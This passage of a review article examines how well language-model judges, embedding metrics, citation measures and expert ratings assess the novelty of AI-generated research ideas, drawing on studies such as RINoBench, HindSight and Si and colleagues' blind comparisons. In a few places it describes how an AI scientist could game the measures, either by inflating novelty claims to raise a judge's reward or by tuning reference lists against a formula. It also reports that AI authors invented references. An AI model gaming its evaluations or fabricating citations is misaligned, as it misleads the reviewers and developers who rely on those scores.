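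Reducing the models' reasoning effort from high to low lowered the judges' scores by at most 7 points, and some judges improved. More elaborate judges didn't do better either. Sternlicht and colleagues tested The AI Scientist's novelty check and the Idea Novelty Checker from Shahid, Radensky and colleagues' *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*. The Idea Novelty Checker retrieves papers, ranks them and compares the idea with the best matches. Four of its designers also worked on the new study, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance. The cheapest single prompt beat both by 8 to 29 points. Part of that gap may come from different standards, since The AI Scientist's check looks for overlap with earlier papers, while the labels reflect what impressed conference reviewers.

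### When judges and experts disagree

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared language-model judges with experts on research questions, which can be judged without assessing a method. Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed the questions behind published computer-science papers, and GPT-5.5 wrote five alternatives from the same background literature. In 50 cases, judges and experts then chose the less obvious of two questions, the original and the best alternative.

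Gemini 3.1 Pro chose GPT-5.5's question over the original in 82% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 52%. Two experts, who didn't know the source of either question, chose the original in 78% and 56% of cases. They described many of the generated questions as narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. An embedding metric would not have detected this, because the original questions were on average slightly closer to those papers than the generated ones were.

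Taking the best of five gives GPT-5.5 an advantage, and if the judges' scores determined which was best, that selection partly explains why they later preferred GPT-5.5. The experts also agreed with each other only 60% of the time, but each expert agreed with each judge even less often, in 22% to 40% of cases. A much larger comparison with ratings from 6,749 scientists also found weak agreement.

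The scoring format also affects the result. Across the whole benchmark, both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the original in 27% of cases when they scored each question separately, and in 49% when they scored the questions side by side. A builder who switches from separate ratings to comparisons could therefore report a large improvement without changing the system.

### Judges that never say "not novel"

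*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) presents RINoBench, which tests whether judges can grade novelty on a scale. It contains 1,381 ideas from ICLR submissions in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave numerical novelty scores. Schopf and Färber excluded papers whose scores differed by more than one point, and converted each remaining paper's average to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel).

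Seven models scored the 277 ideas set aside for testing. They received each idea with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, and had to explain their scores. None correctly identified any of the 15 ideas that reviewers had scored 1. Most of their scores were 3 or 4.

GPT-5 had the highest macro-F1, at 17.2, but picking scores at random would give about 18.5. The models' average error was between 0.93 and 1.04 points, larger than the 0.86 from answering 3 every time.

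The explanations were much better than the scores. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. Another model judged which points matched, and longer explanations have more chances to match, but very few of the points were invented. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that its score is right. Information Matters' *Can AI Really Understand Scientific Novelty?* (2026) describes a similar result. On *NovBench*, a test built on 1,684 pairs of papers and reviews, models wrote fluent evaluations but struggled with fine distinctions.

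Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, found the same crowding in the middle with six newer models, the best of which scored 17.1. They suspected that a model's internal state contains a better estimate of novelty than the answer it writes, and designed a method to extract it:

1. The model reads the idea and the related work, and reasons about novelty without giving a number.
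2. When the reasoning ends, a program takes the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers from its last layer. A small statistical classifier, trained on 1,104 ideas with reviewers' scores, uses it to predict the category.
3. The program adds that category to the text, and the model writes an explanation to go with it.

Across nine open models, this method improved macro-F1 by an average of 22.3% over the best alternative for each model. The alternatives included fine-tuning, which also used reviewers' scores, so access to those scores doesn't fully explain the gain. Most of the models also began to identify some of the ideas scored 1 and 5.

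But the resulting scores were only 20.0 to 25.2, not far above random guessing. The reasoning also seems to add little, since a classifier that used the hidden state from the start of the reasoning averaged about 20, compared with about 22 using the hidden state from the end. Models may contain some information about novelty that their answers don't reflect, but this method hasn't found much of it.

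### Claims of novelty in the text

A language model that sees only an abstract can't check whether the abstract's claims are true. Kousha and Thelwall found that ChatGPT gave slightly higher originality scores to British articles whose abstracts claim novelty. The difference was between 0.07 and 0.13 points on a scale from 1 to 4, depending on the broad research area. Abstracts with more than one type of claim, such as being first and using a novel method, scored higher still.

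In 33 of 34 fields, ChatGPT ranked articles with novelty claims more favourably, relative to the assessment's own results, than it ranked other articles. However, the assessment's scores for individual articles had been deleted, so the comparison uses the average for each department. It can't show whether an expert would have given those particular articles lower scores.

Experiments that change only a paper's wording give better evidence of cause than these comparisons. Kousha and Thelwall describe one by M. Li and colleagues, who had language models rewrite 120 ICLR submissions to make the novelty claims more assertive or more cautious. Five model reviewers generally gave the assertive versions higher scores and the cautious versions lower scores, though the effects varied by model. These were overall review scores, not novelty scores, and most such experiments use machine-learning papers.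 Still, making stronger claims would be an easy way for an AI scientist trained on a judge's scores to increase its reward.

### Comparing judgements with later research

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, avoids asking experts and instead checks whether later papers resemble the ideas. Llama 3.3 70B generated 200 AI research ideas, half with access to papers from before June 2023 and half from only the name of a topic. Jiang compared them with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. An idea scored zero if no paper was similar enough. Otherwise it received the highest impact score among its matches:

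impact = 0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 × (1 for a top conference, otherwise 0)

The ideas based on literature had an average HindSight score of 0.297, compared with 0.119 for the others. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated the two groups almost equally overall, and rated the ideas based on literature as less novel. Among the ideas based on literature, its novelty ratings correlated at −0.29 with the HindSight scores. Jiang concludes that judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. For example, the judge gave 8 out of 10 to a proposal for a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI agents, but the proposal matched no later paper.

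The negative correlation doesn't show that the novelty ratings were wrong. HindSight measures whether an idea resembles later successful papers, and a familiar idea in a busy field would often match several. An unusual idea might match none because nobody pursued it. Jiang acknowledges that the method favours conformity.

The time limit also has a flaw. Llama's training data ran to December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so the model could have seen some of the "future" papers, though Jiang treats the overlap as a safety margin. One of the successes matched IP-Adapter, a method published in August 2023 for guiding image generators. HindSight is therefore better evidence that the judge can't predict impact than that it can't recognise novelty.

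### The case for using judges

Experts can't read every idea a model can generate. The professor needed about five hours for 30 pairs, or ten minutes per pair. At low reasoning effort, Opus 4.6 rated the 299 human papers in Sternlicht and colleagues' test for $2.43, less than one cent per paper, and reached a macro-F1 of 74. At high effort, it cost $13.67 and reached 81. That may be accurate enough to put the weakest ideas at the bottom of a reading list, but the test included only papers from the two extremes, so it provides little evidence about the many ideas between them.

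A structured procedure can also help. ClaimNov raised fewer false alarms when it judged each contribution separately before the whole idea, and LENS, which collects arguments for and against a paper's novelty, agreed with experts more than competing methods did. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2026) models its procedure on how expert reviewers assess novelty. Researchers have also trained a reward model on scientists' ratings. These methods still need testing on the kind of ideas they will judge, since Sternlicht and colleagues found that the judge least affected by a prompt change on human papers could be the most affected on generated ones.

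A builder can detect some of this instability with little effort by running several prompts and judges on the same ideas. If an idea wins a comparison under one prompt and loses it under another, an engineer should review it before the system discards it. Agreement is less informative, because all the judges might have missed the same earlier paper.

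## Do AI-generated ideas range as widely as human research?

Judges and novelty checks compare an idea with earlier work or with one rival at a time, so they can approve many nearly identical ideas, such as the pump agent's heartbeat program applied to lifts, escalators and wind turbines. Anyone who runs an AI scientist a thousand times also needs to know how widely the resulting ideas range.

The usual measure is breadth, the average distance between every two ideas in a set:

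breadth = (sum of the distances between all pairs) / (number of pairs)

Suppose the embeddings of the lift and escalator ideas lie 0.10 apart, and the turbine idea lies 0.15 from one and 0.17 from the other. The breadth is (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.17) / 3 = 0.14. If the agent replaces the turbine idea with the proposal that failures spread through a network of pumps like an infection through people, which lies 0.50 from each of the other two, the breadth rises to 0.37.

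The average distance between pairs of ideas doesn't show how the ideas are arranged. If a set contains fifty near-copies of one idea and fifty of another, and the two ideas are 0.8 apart, its breadth is about 0.40. A set of a hundred different ideas, each 0.40 from all the others, has the same breadth.

### Ideas from five starting papers

Outside science, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) applies a similar average to product ideas and finds that GPT-4's were more alike than people's. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) make the largest comparison with scientific papers. They gave agents the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked for a new research idea, repeating this with thousands of sets from 155 research areas in 12 fields.

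They tested five agent frameworks. One was a single prompt with no search. The others were the idea-generating stage of The AI Scientist, ResearchAgent, Agent Laboratory, and a version of Co-Scientist, in which hypotheses compete in a tournament. These four could search for more papers, but only among those available when the starting papers came out. With five language models, the frameworks produced 219,655 usable ideas. Every prompt included a request for novelty, and Agent Laboratory's included the phrase "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

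A language model then reduced each idea and each human paper to a research question and a method, so that all of them had the same format before embedding. Tang and Yang compared the ideas with the papers on four measures.

| Measure | What it measures | AI ideas | Human papers | Human papers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration breadth | Average distance between ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 | The starting papers |
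| Exploration distance | Distance from the average embedding of the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | Later papers that cite at least one of the five |
| Frontier alignment | Share of the field's most frequent keywords (the top 10%) in the following year that the ideas cover together | 28.5% | 36.5% | Later papers that cite at least one of the five |
| Potential impact | Average citation score of the 20 nearest human papers | 0.387 | 0.492 | Later papers that cite at least one of the five |

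The citation score is the logarithm of 1 plus a paper's citations, minus the average for its research area and year.

Combining ideas from different systems didn't make them as varied as human research. Within a research area, ideas from different frameworks were on average 0.572 apart and ideas from different models 0.570, both below the human figure. The ideas differed from their five starting papers mainly in method. About 90% had a method absent from those papers, but only 10.5% had a new research question. Tang and Yang conclude that current agents are better at developing ideas close to existing work than at broadening science.

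Some of the headline gaps may be too large, because they exceed the average of the gaps Tang and Yang list for each field. The twelve field gaps average 0.030 for breadth, compared with a headline figure of 0.045. They average 0.064 for distance, compared with 0.088, and 0.073 for impact, compared with 0.105. For keyword coverage, the average matches the headline figure of 8 percentage points. Each field had the same number of starting sets, so differences in field size don't obviously explain the mismatches.

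### Does a short distance mean a similar idea?

Embeddings can be poor at recognising similar ideas. In one test in *StructSim* (2026), people and embedding methods chose which of two ideas was more like a third. Four embedding methods matched the human majority in only 51% to 56% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. In a second test, experts rated how much novelty selected ideas added to an existing set. Ideas selected by embedding distance averaged 2.12 out of 5, and those selected by comparing graphs of their structure averaged 3.37.

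Tang and Yang used a different embedding model, and averaging over so many ideas removes random errors, but not an error that affects all the AI ideas in the same way. For instance, a proposal written in a few minutes is probably vaguer than the abstract of a finished study, and vague descriptions may have more similar embeddings.

The instructions may have had a similar effect. Agent Laboratory prompted its agents to specify machine-learning models and datasets, even when the starting papers were about forest governance or Banach spaces. Its ideas had the greatest distance from their starting papers of any framework (0.382) but the lowest breadth (0.541). Adding machine learning to every idea would produce this pattern, so a large distance from the starting papers is weak evidence that a system explores widely.

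### Are the human papers a fair baseline?

Each AI idea had to build on five papers at once, and a mixture of five papers tends to lie near the middle of them. Such mixtures will usually be less spread out than the papers themselves, even if every mixture is new. This could partly explain why the AI ideas ranged less widely than human research.

It also affects the distance measure. If s is the average cosine similarity between the five starting papers, the papers themselves lie on average about

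1 − √((1 + 4s) / 5)

from their own centre. If they were as far apart as typical human papers in the same area, s would be about 0.40 and this distance about 0.28. The AI ideas, at 0.322, would then lie only slightly further out than the papers they started from, which supports Tang and Yang's description of them as local.

The later human papers lie further out, at 0.410, but they only had to cite one of the five. A paper about bridges would count as a follow-up to the pump study even if it cited that study only for its choice of vibration sensor. A survey cited by Arts and colleagues found that such loose links are common.

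Authors, and usually referees, had also screened the human papers. Most of the frameworks revised or ranked their ideas before choosing one, but Tang and Yang kept the final idea from every run that produced a usable one, even if it was weak. A fairer test would ask researchers for proposals based on the same five abstracts and compare those proposals with the agents'.

The human baseline is also changing. In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) compared over 26,000 papers with fixed-size samples of work from the preceding five years. The share of text that closely resembled this earlier work rose from an average of 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025. They suspect that writing with language models contributed, but haven't established the cause. If they are right, some of the recent papers in a "human" baseline are partly machine-written.

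### Would other papers or better models help?

How widely a model's ideas range depends heavily on the papers it starts from. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of eight machine-learning papers and asked for several ideas from each set. In the main comparison, ideas from a single set were 5.6% to 17.9% less spread out than ideas based on the topic name alone. When the team pooled ideas from different sets, the collection was 10.2% to 18.1% broader than one produced without literature for four of the five ways of choosing papers.

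Wang and colleagues also removed one paper at a time from the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In 79.3% of ideas, one or two of the eight papers had the most influence on all four parts of the idea, from its motivation to its validation. The first paper in the prompt had the most influence, even after the team shuffled the order. An AI scientist that runs the same search every time may therefore keep relying on the same few papers, and varying the search could widen its range of ideas. But Tang and Yang used many different starting sets in each research area and still found a gap in breadth.

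Four of the five models tested were fairly small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. If model size were the main cause of the gap, the fifth, GPT-5.4, should have narrowed it. Instead, its ideas had the lowest breadth of any model's (0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers) and stayed closest to the starting papers. This evidence is limited because budget constraints restricted GPT-5.4 to 2,400 runs on papers from 2022.

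Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a newer model. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest quality ratings of three commercial models, but its broadest collection scored 0.342 for breadth, compared with 0.400 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 0.378 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When they switched reasoning on in four open models, average quality rose and breadth fell slightly, from 0.424 to 0.413, although some other comparisons have found that reasoning models range more widely than others. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026.

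### Popular topics and popular neighbours

The keyword score is higher when ideas cover subjects that are popular the following year. A high score may show that an agent understands where a field is going, but an original idea on an unfashionable subject would add nothing to it. The single prompt without search covered 33.1% of the keywords, slightly more than any of the four frameworks that could search. The more elaborate agents' ideas may have been less relevant or more unusual, and the score would be low in either case.

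Coverage also grows with the number of ideas. GPT-5.4's much smaller collection covered 7.3%, but the human papers matched to it covered only 14.2%.

The impact measure is even weaker. Tang and Yang tested it on 16,500 human papers and found a correlation of 0.155 between a paper's own citation score and its neighbours' average. Squaring this gives 0.024, so neighbours account for only about 2% of the variation in citation ranks. The measure therefore can't identify which ideas are worth pursuing. An idea that opened a new subject would also have no close neighbours to compare it with.

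The comparison may also be uneven. Tang and Yang use the neighbour score for both groups in their formula, but in their results table they describe the human figures as the papers' own citations. If that description is right, the gap of 0.105 is between two different quantities.

### Why is mathematics an exception?

AI ideas had lower breadth than human papers in eleven of the twelve fields. In mathematics, their breadth was higher by 0.008, which was not statistically significant. Tang and Yang offer no explanation. Mathematicians may describe very different theorems in similar formal language, which would place their papers close together and lower the measured breadth of human work. Or agents may have added assorted computing methods because the prompts required experiments, which pure mathematicians rarely run. Those methods would make the proposals more varied without adding new mathematics.

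Either way, the agents' mathematical ideas were still 0.045 closer to the starting papers than later human work was, and they covered about 10 percentage points fewer of the next year's keywords. The exception therefore doesn't show that the agents explored mathematics more widely than people do.

### When an agent writes the reference list

Citation metrics don't use embeddings, but they depend on a reference list reflecting how a person drew on earlier work. Nobody appears to have published rare-pair or disruption scores for papers written by AI scientists, so one can only infer the problems with using these metrics on such papers from how language models cite.

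Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed the citation sentences from 1,746 language-processing papers and had six models write replacements with real references. The models mostly chose papers with more citations than those the human authors had chosen, up to about 4.5 times as many, except in sentences that criticised earlier work. They chose work by the paper's authors or their direct collaborators at most 1.6% of the time, compared with 7% to 10% for people. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the papers that models cited had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, in fields where the median was 50 to 100.

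Citing famous sources would push a paper's disruption index towards zero. If 1,000 later papers instead of 20 cited the pump study's sources but not the study itself, its index would fall from 0.33 to about 0.02.

Some AI-generated references don't exist. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference that required AI agents to be the main authors. A program searched the web for every reference in the 253 complete submissions and flagged at least one as possibly invented in 142 of them. In Liu and colleagues' test, a citation database contained 86.7% of the human references but only 39.5% to 81.9% of the models'. An AI scientist that selects its references from a database should invent fewer.

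A missing reference can change a score drastically. If the database can't match the pump study's cardiology reference, the four unusual pairs disappear and the study's 10th-percentile z rises from −2 to about 120, which makes it look entirely conventional. If none of the references match, the study's disruption index can rise to its maximum, as it does for human papers with missing records. Invented references therefore raise that index, while famous ones lower it.

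Agents could also add unusual citations on purpose. A paper with twenty engineering references has 190 pairs of references, all ordinary. Adding two cardiology references raises the total to 231 pairs. Of these, 40, or 17%, join the two fields, so the 10th percentile can fall from about 120 to about −2. An agent could test thousands of reference lists against the formula before submitting the paper.

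Even with accurate reference lists, the choice of metric would matter. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) reports that, across 41 million papers, those that combined more distant knowledge tended to be less disruptive. Among 3,382 papers with both a preprint and a published version, those that became more atypical in the published version tended to become less disruptive. An AI scientist could therefore look more original than people on one of these metrics and less original on the other.

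### New combinations and new phrases

The choice of metric matters a great deal, as evidence from people who use AI in their research shows. Ding and colleagues compared 697,551 papers that used AI with 430,165 that didn't. They counted how many ranked in the top tenth of their field for rare journal combinations, and how many introduced a phrase that a later paper reused. The differences below are adjusted for field, year, team size and similar factors.

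| Papers | Top tenth for rare combinations | Adjusted difference from papers without AI | New phrase | Adjusted difference from papers without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 9.6% | – | 22.4% | – |
| All papers using AI | 21.8% | +16.1 points | 20.6% | +5.0 points |
| AI applied as a tool | 27.0% | +19.1 points | 17.9% | +2.3 points |
| AI adapted to the problem | 17.0% | +12.0 points | 23.4% | +10.2 points |
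| New AI methods | 15.2% | +10.3 points | 23.4% | +7.3 points |

After adjustment, papers that use AI score higher on both measures than papers that don't, but the most novel use of AI depends on the measure. Of the three uses, applying an existing model as a tool ranks first for rare combinations and last for new phrases. The two measures differ even more before adjustment, because papers using AI as a tool then introduce new phrases less often than papers without AI.

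Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage in combinations may be largely mechanical. A biologist who uses an image-recognition model has to cite both biology and computer science, and the score counts those citations as unusual whether or not the biology is new. The study also can't detect whether AI suggested a paper's idea or wrote its text, so it doesn't measure the originality of AI scientists. A better test of the combination score would compare papers that use AI with papers that borrow a non-AI method from another field, such as a statistical technique.

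## How do experts rate AI-generated ideas, and do the ratings survive testing?

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) was the first large test in which experts rated a mix of AI and human ideas without knowing which were which. They rated the AI ideas as more novel.

### A blind comparison

The team recruited 49 language-processing researchers to write one idea each and 79 to review ideas. Some did both, so 104 people took part. The team limited the ideas to new ways of prompting language models because other researchers could later carry these out cheaply. For each human idea, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated one on the same topic. The agent retrieved papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and put the rest through a tournament that the same model judged. A third group contained AI ideas that Si picked by hand from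 the same pool.

Every proposal followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them all in the same style. In a small test, experts then did no better than chance at telling AI ideas from human ones. Each idea received two to four reviews, with scores from 1 to 10.

Human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty, AI ideas picked by the agent 5.64, and AI ideas picked by hand 5.81. The gap between the first two is about 0.45 standard deviations, so a random review of an AI idea would have a higher novelty score than one of a human idea roughly 62% of the time, counting each tie as half. The gap remained when Si and colleagues averaged the scores by idea or by reviewer. However, the overall scores of the human ideas and the agent's picks were close (4.68 and 4.85), and the AI ideas looked slightly less feasible, though that difference could be chance.

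The human writers didn't submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their submission in the top 43% of their past ideas. The agent submitted the ideas it ranked highest out of thousands. The AI proposals also averaged 1,186 words, compared with 902 for the human ones, which may have made them look better developed. Sternlicht and colleagues used top-rated conference papers, which were a much harder comparison.

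### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Reviewers of a proposal have to imagine how its experiments would turn out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, paid 43 researchers to carry out proposed experiments, 24 working from AI ideas and 19 from human ones. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea on a topic they preferred, without knowing its source, and spent an average of 103 hours turning it into a four-page paper. They could change experimental details but not the core method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code blind.

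| Score (1–10) | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project | Change | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

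The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas' final scores were higher on each measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant when the analysis used one average score per project. The AI ideas therefore lost their lead, but the study does not establish that the human ideas were better.

The effectiveness scores fell because the second group of reviewers had results, while the first had to guess whether a method would work. One reviewer complained that an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Parts of some AI proposals were also impractical. Six included studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, and one relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

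The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't make its central idea any older. Reviewers may have recognised familiar methods once they could see exactly what the code did, in which case the early novelty scores were too high. Or poor results may have lowered their opinion of everything, including novelty, in which case the later scores were too low. In the first study, novelty and excitement scores had a correlation of 0.72, so reviewers didn't judge the two entirely independently. The second group could also count papers published up to December 2024 as earlier work, but that rule applied equally to the human ideas, whose average novelty score hardly changed.

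The average rating of human ideas was stable, but that doesn't show that the ratings of individual human ideas were reliable. The correlation between a proposal's novelty score and the finished project's was −0.08 for human ideas and −0.02 for AI ideas. Samples this small could hide a moderate relationship, but there is no sign here that reviewers of a proposal could predict how novel the finished project would seem.

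Some newer studies also ask reviewers to rate how likely a proposal is to succeed, which separates its promise from its originality. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether language models share researchers' taste in ideas, does this with blinded reviewers. These forecasts need checking too, since predicted effectiveness was one of the scores that fell most in the follow-up.

### Asking scientists about their own research questions

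Si and colleagues tested one model in one area of computer science. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked researchers who had recently written preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge AI hypotheses about questions from their papers. A language model extracted the question and some background from each paper, and a filter removed text that gave away the author's hypothesis. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses.

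Each author received five hypotheses, chosen to be as different as possible, and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They also said how willing they would be to pursue each one. Of 112,101 people invited, 6,749 (about 6%) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 complete sets of ratings. Respondents resembled non-respondents in age, output, citations and earlier use of AI, but may have differed in their attitudes to AI.

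The authors judged novelty against the background text they were shown. A hypothesis that merely rephrased that text scored 1, and one that departed from it in an unconventional way could score 9, even if it had been published years before. The authors also knew that the hypotheses came from AI and had no human ones to rate, so the ratings can't show whether AI ideas are more or less novel than human ideas.

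### Similar ideas and missing null hypotheses

Bao and colleagues also compared the hypotheses with each other and found that those from non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through the problem at length, were the most alike. Hypotheses from reasoning models differed more from each other, from those of non-reasoning models and from people's.

Bao and colleagues showed that reasoning models' ideas range more widely than other models' ideas, but they could draw no robust conclusion about how reasoning models compare with people, so their result doesn't contradict Tang and Yang's finding that AI ideas range less widely than human papers. It fits less well with Wang and colleagues' experiment, where switching reasoning on slightly narrowed the range of the same models' ideas. Bao and colleagues compared different models, so other differences between them may have contributed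 to the gap, although they say size alone doesn't explain it. Part of their evidence also comes from flattening embeddings onto a map of two or three dimensions, which can distort the distances between ideas that aren't close neighbours. Most of the models date from the time of GPT-4o and o3, so newer ones may behave differently.

In the first study by Si and colleagues, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas per topic were distinct. A reviewer who saw one winning proposal could not have known this, so *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares whole distributions of ideas.

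Null hypotheses, which state that one thing has no effect on or relationship to another, were especially scarce. An example is "a pump's vibration carries no information about when it will fail". People rarely proposed them, and every model, including agents that could search the web, generated them even less often. Bao and colleagues suggest this is because scientists seldom publish null results, so few appear in the models' training data.

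The instructions may have contributed to the shortage of null hypotheses. They specified "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses, and a model that has learned that null results are hard to publish might leave them out. The program that counted null hypotheses was also trained on examples written by a language model. It was 99.5% accurate on those examples but may be less accurate on hypotheses written by people, who may phrase them less predictably. Asking models directly for null hypotheses would show whether they can't produce good ones or just don't produce them unless asked.

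### What scientists want to pursue

Authors were most willing to pursue hypotheses they thought were probably true. When an author rated one hypothesis a point higher than another for probability, they were also 0.31 points more willing to pursue it. An extra point for novelty added 0.12, about the same as an extra point for feasibility.

They also favoured hypotheses like their own. According to the regression estimates, an author would rate an AI hypothesis about 0.63 points less novel but 0.68 points more likely to be true if its embedding similarity to their own hypothesis were 0.2 higher. They would also be about 0.26 points more willing to pursue it than its ratings alone would predict.

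The lower novelty rating is reasonable, because the author has already had a similar idea. The preference for such ideas matters when someone measures originality by researchers' willingness to pursue an idea. It also matters when someone trains an AI scientist to increase that willingness, because the system would learn to propose ideas the researchers have already had.

Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, especially in social science, but they didn't rate them significantly lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. So an expert may rate an idea's novelty fairly and still not want to work on it. Social scientists of all ages rated the AI hypotheses lower on all three qualities than scientists in other fields did.

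### Interesting ideas and novel ideas

In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) also asked experienced scientists how interesting they found AI-generated ideas. Their system, SciMuse, proposes collaborations between two researchers. It draws on the researchers' recent papers and on a network of scientific concepts built from 58 million papers, and GPT-4 writes the ideas. At the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, 110 research group leaders gave 4,451 ratings from 1 to 5. The average was 2.40 and the most common rating was 1, although about a quarter of the ideas received a 4 or 5.

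Gu and Krenn treat interest as a sign that an idea deserves further thought. They point out that an idea can be novel but too obscure to engage anyone, or interesting but currently impractical. Interest also depends on the reader, even though the earlier literature is the same for everyone. A cardiologist might find the pump study fascinating because it uses cardiology in an unexpected place, while a water engineer who has heard similar proposals might give it a 1.

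The further apart the two researchers' fields were, the less interesting the group leader tended to find the idea (correlation −0.22). Common novelty metrics based on unusual combinations would generally give a higher score to ideas that join distant fields. But the group leader was always one of the two researchers, so a distant collaboration was also further from their own work. They may have preferred familiar subjects, as the authors in Bao and colleagues' study did.

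A later version of the paper adds a small blind comparison. Seven doctoral students wrote 148 ideas, spending ten minutes on each with no internet access, and six group leaders in physics-related fields rated them alongside AI ideas. The average rating was 2.47 for the human ideas, 2.50 for GPT-4's and 2.58 for those from the much newer GPT-5.2. These differences could easily be due to chance. The results suggest that the models matched students working quickly from the same material, but they don't show whether the models would match students who had more time.

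### Can a model learn the experts' ratings?

Developers who use expert ratings as the standard will want a cheap way to predict them. Bao and colleagues gave three language-model judges the same criteria as the scientists. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, correlations with expert ratings of 93 ideas were similar, at 0.384 for a purpose-built novelty checker and 0.385 for GPT-5 Mini.

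AI judges did somewhat better when Bao and colleagues asked them to choose between two hypotheses. The best judge, OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, agreed with the scientist about which was more novel 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it scored the two separately, its accuracy was 43%, probably because it often gave both the same score. But the judges' direct choices changed when the question was reworded, much as verdicts did in Sternlicht and colleagues' tests.

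The team then trained an open model, Qwen3-14B, as a reward model on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. On new pairs, it picked the hypothesis rated more novel 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. Bao and colleagues compare these rates with human reviewers' 61% agreement about which of two papers was better.

The reward model clearly learned something, but these figures don't show that it judges novelty better than people do. The 61% comes from overall scores for finished papers submitted to conferences, many of them in computing. The reward model predicted one scientist's novelty ratings of short hypotheses, and its input included that scientist's own hypotheses. Since scientists rate hypotheses like their own as less novel, the model could have gained accuracy by choosing whichever hypothesis in a pair was less similar to the scientist's own. Testing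 it on pairs in which both hypotheses are equally similar to the scientist's own could rule this out. The scientists also judged novelty against a short background text, so even a model that reproduced their ratings perfectly could miss an earlier paper showing that a hypothesis wasn't new.

### How far can experts serve as the standard?

Experts often disagree about proposals. In Si and colleagues' first study, half of each idea's reviewers picked out the strongest and weakest quarter of the ideas, and the other half agreed with that division only 56.1% of the time. By the same measure, reviewers agreed more often about finished papers, at 66.0% for papers submitted to the conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 71.9% for papers about language models submitted to ICLR in 2024.

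In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students compared each of 60 AI proposals with a proposal derived from a published paper. The AI proposals won 25 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10. This result is hard to interpret because the students were unanimous in only 5% to 12% of cases, depending on the comparison and the question. If each could choose either proposal or a tie, random answers would be unanimous about 11% of the time. The even result may mean that the proposals were equally good, or that the students couldn't tell which was better.

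Even the same expert may rate an idea differently the second time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 scientists rate a human-written idea and then, typically about three weeks later, rate it again among other ideas. The two originality ratings had an agreement score of 0.60, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the 0-to-10 scale for overall quality, one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to clearly exceed the usual noise.

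The researchers also adjusted an idea-selection system to match the first ratings. The ideas it selected next scored better, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers accounted for how each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed. Without that check, a developer could have reported a shift in the raters' standards as progress.

Hiding an idea's source from reviewers doesn't always work. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers correctly identified AI-written proposals 79% of the time and human-written ones 72% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 identified all 32 proposals correctly. The source may therefore be harder to hide from a model judge than from a person, which could bias the ratings if the judge prefers machine-written text.

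The first study averaged hundreds of reviews, so its novelty gap is believable as a measure of how experts rated those proposals. But averaging can't remove an error that most reviewers share, such as being impressed by an ambitious plan.

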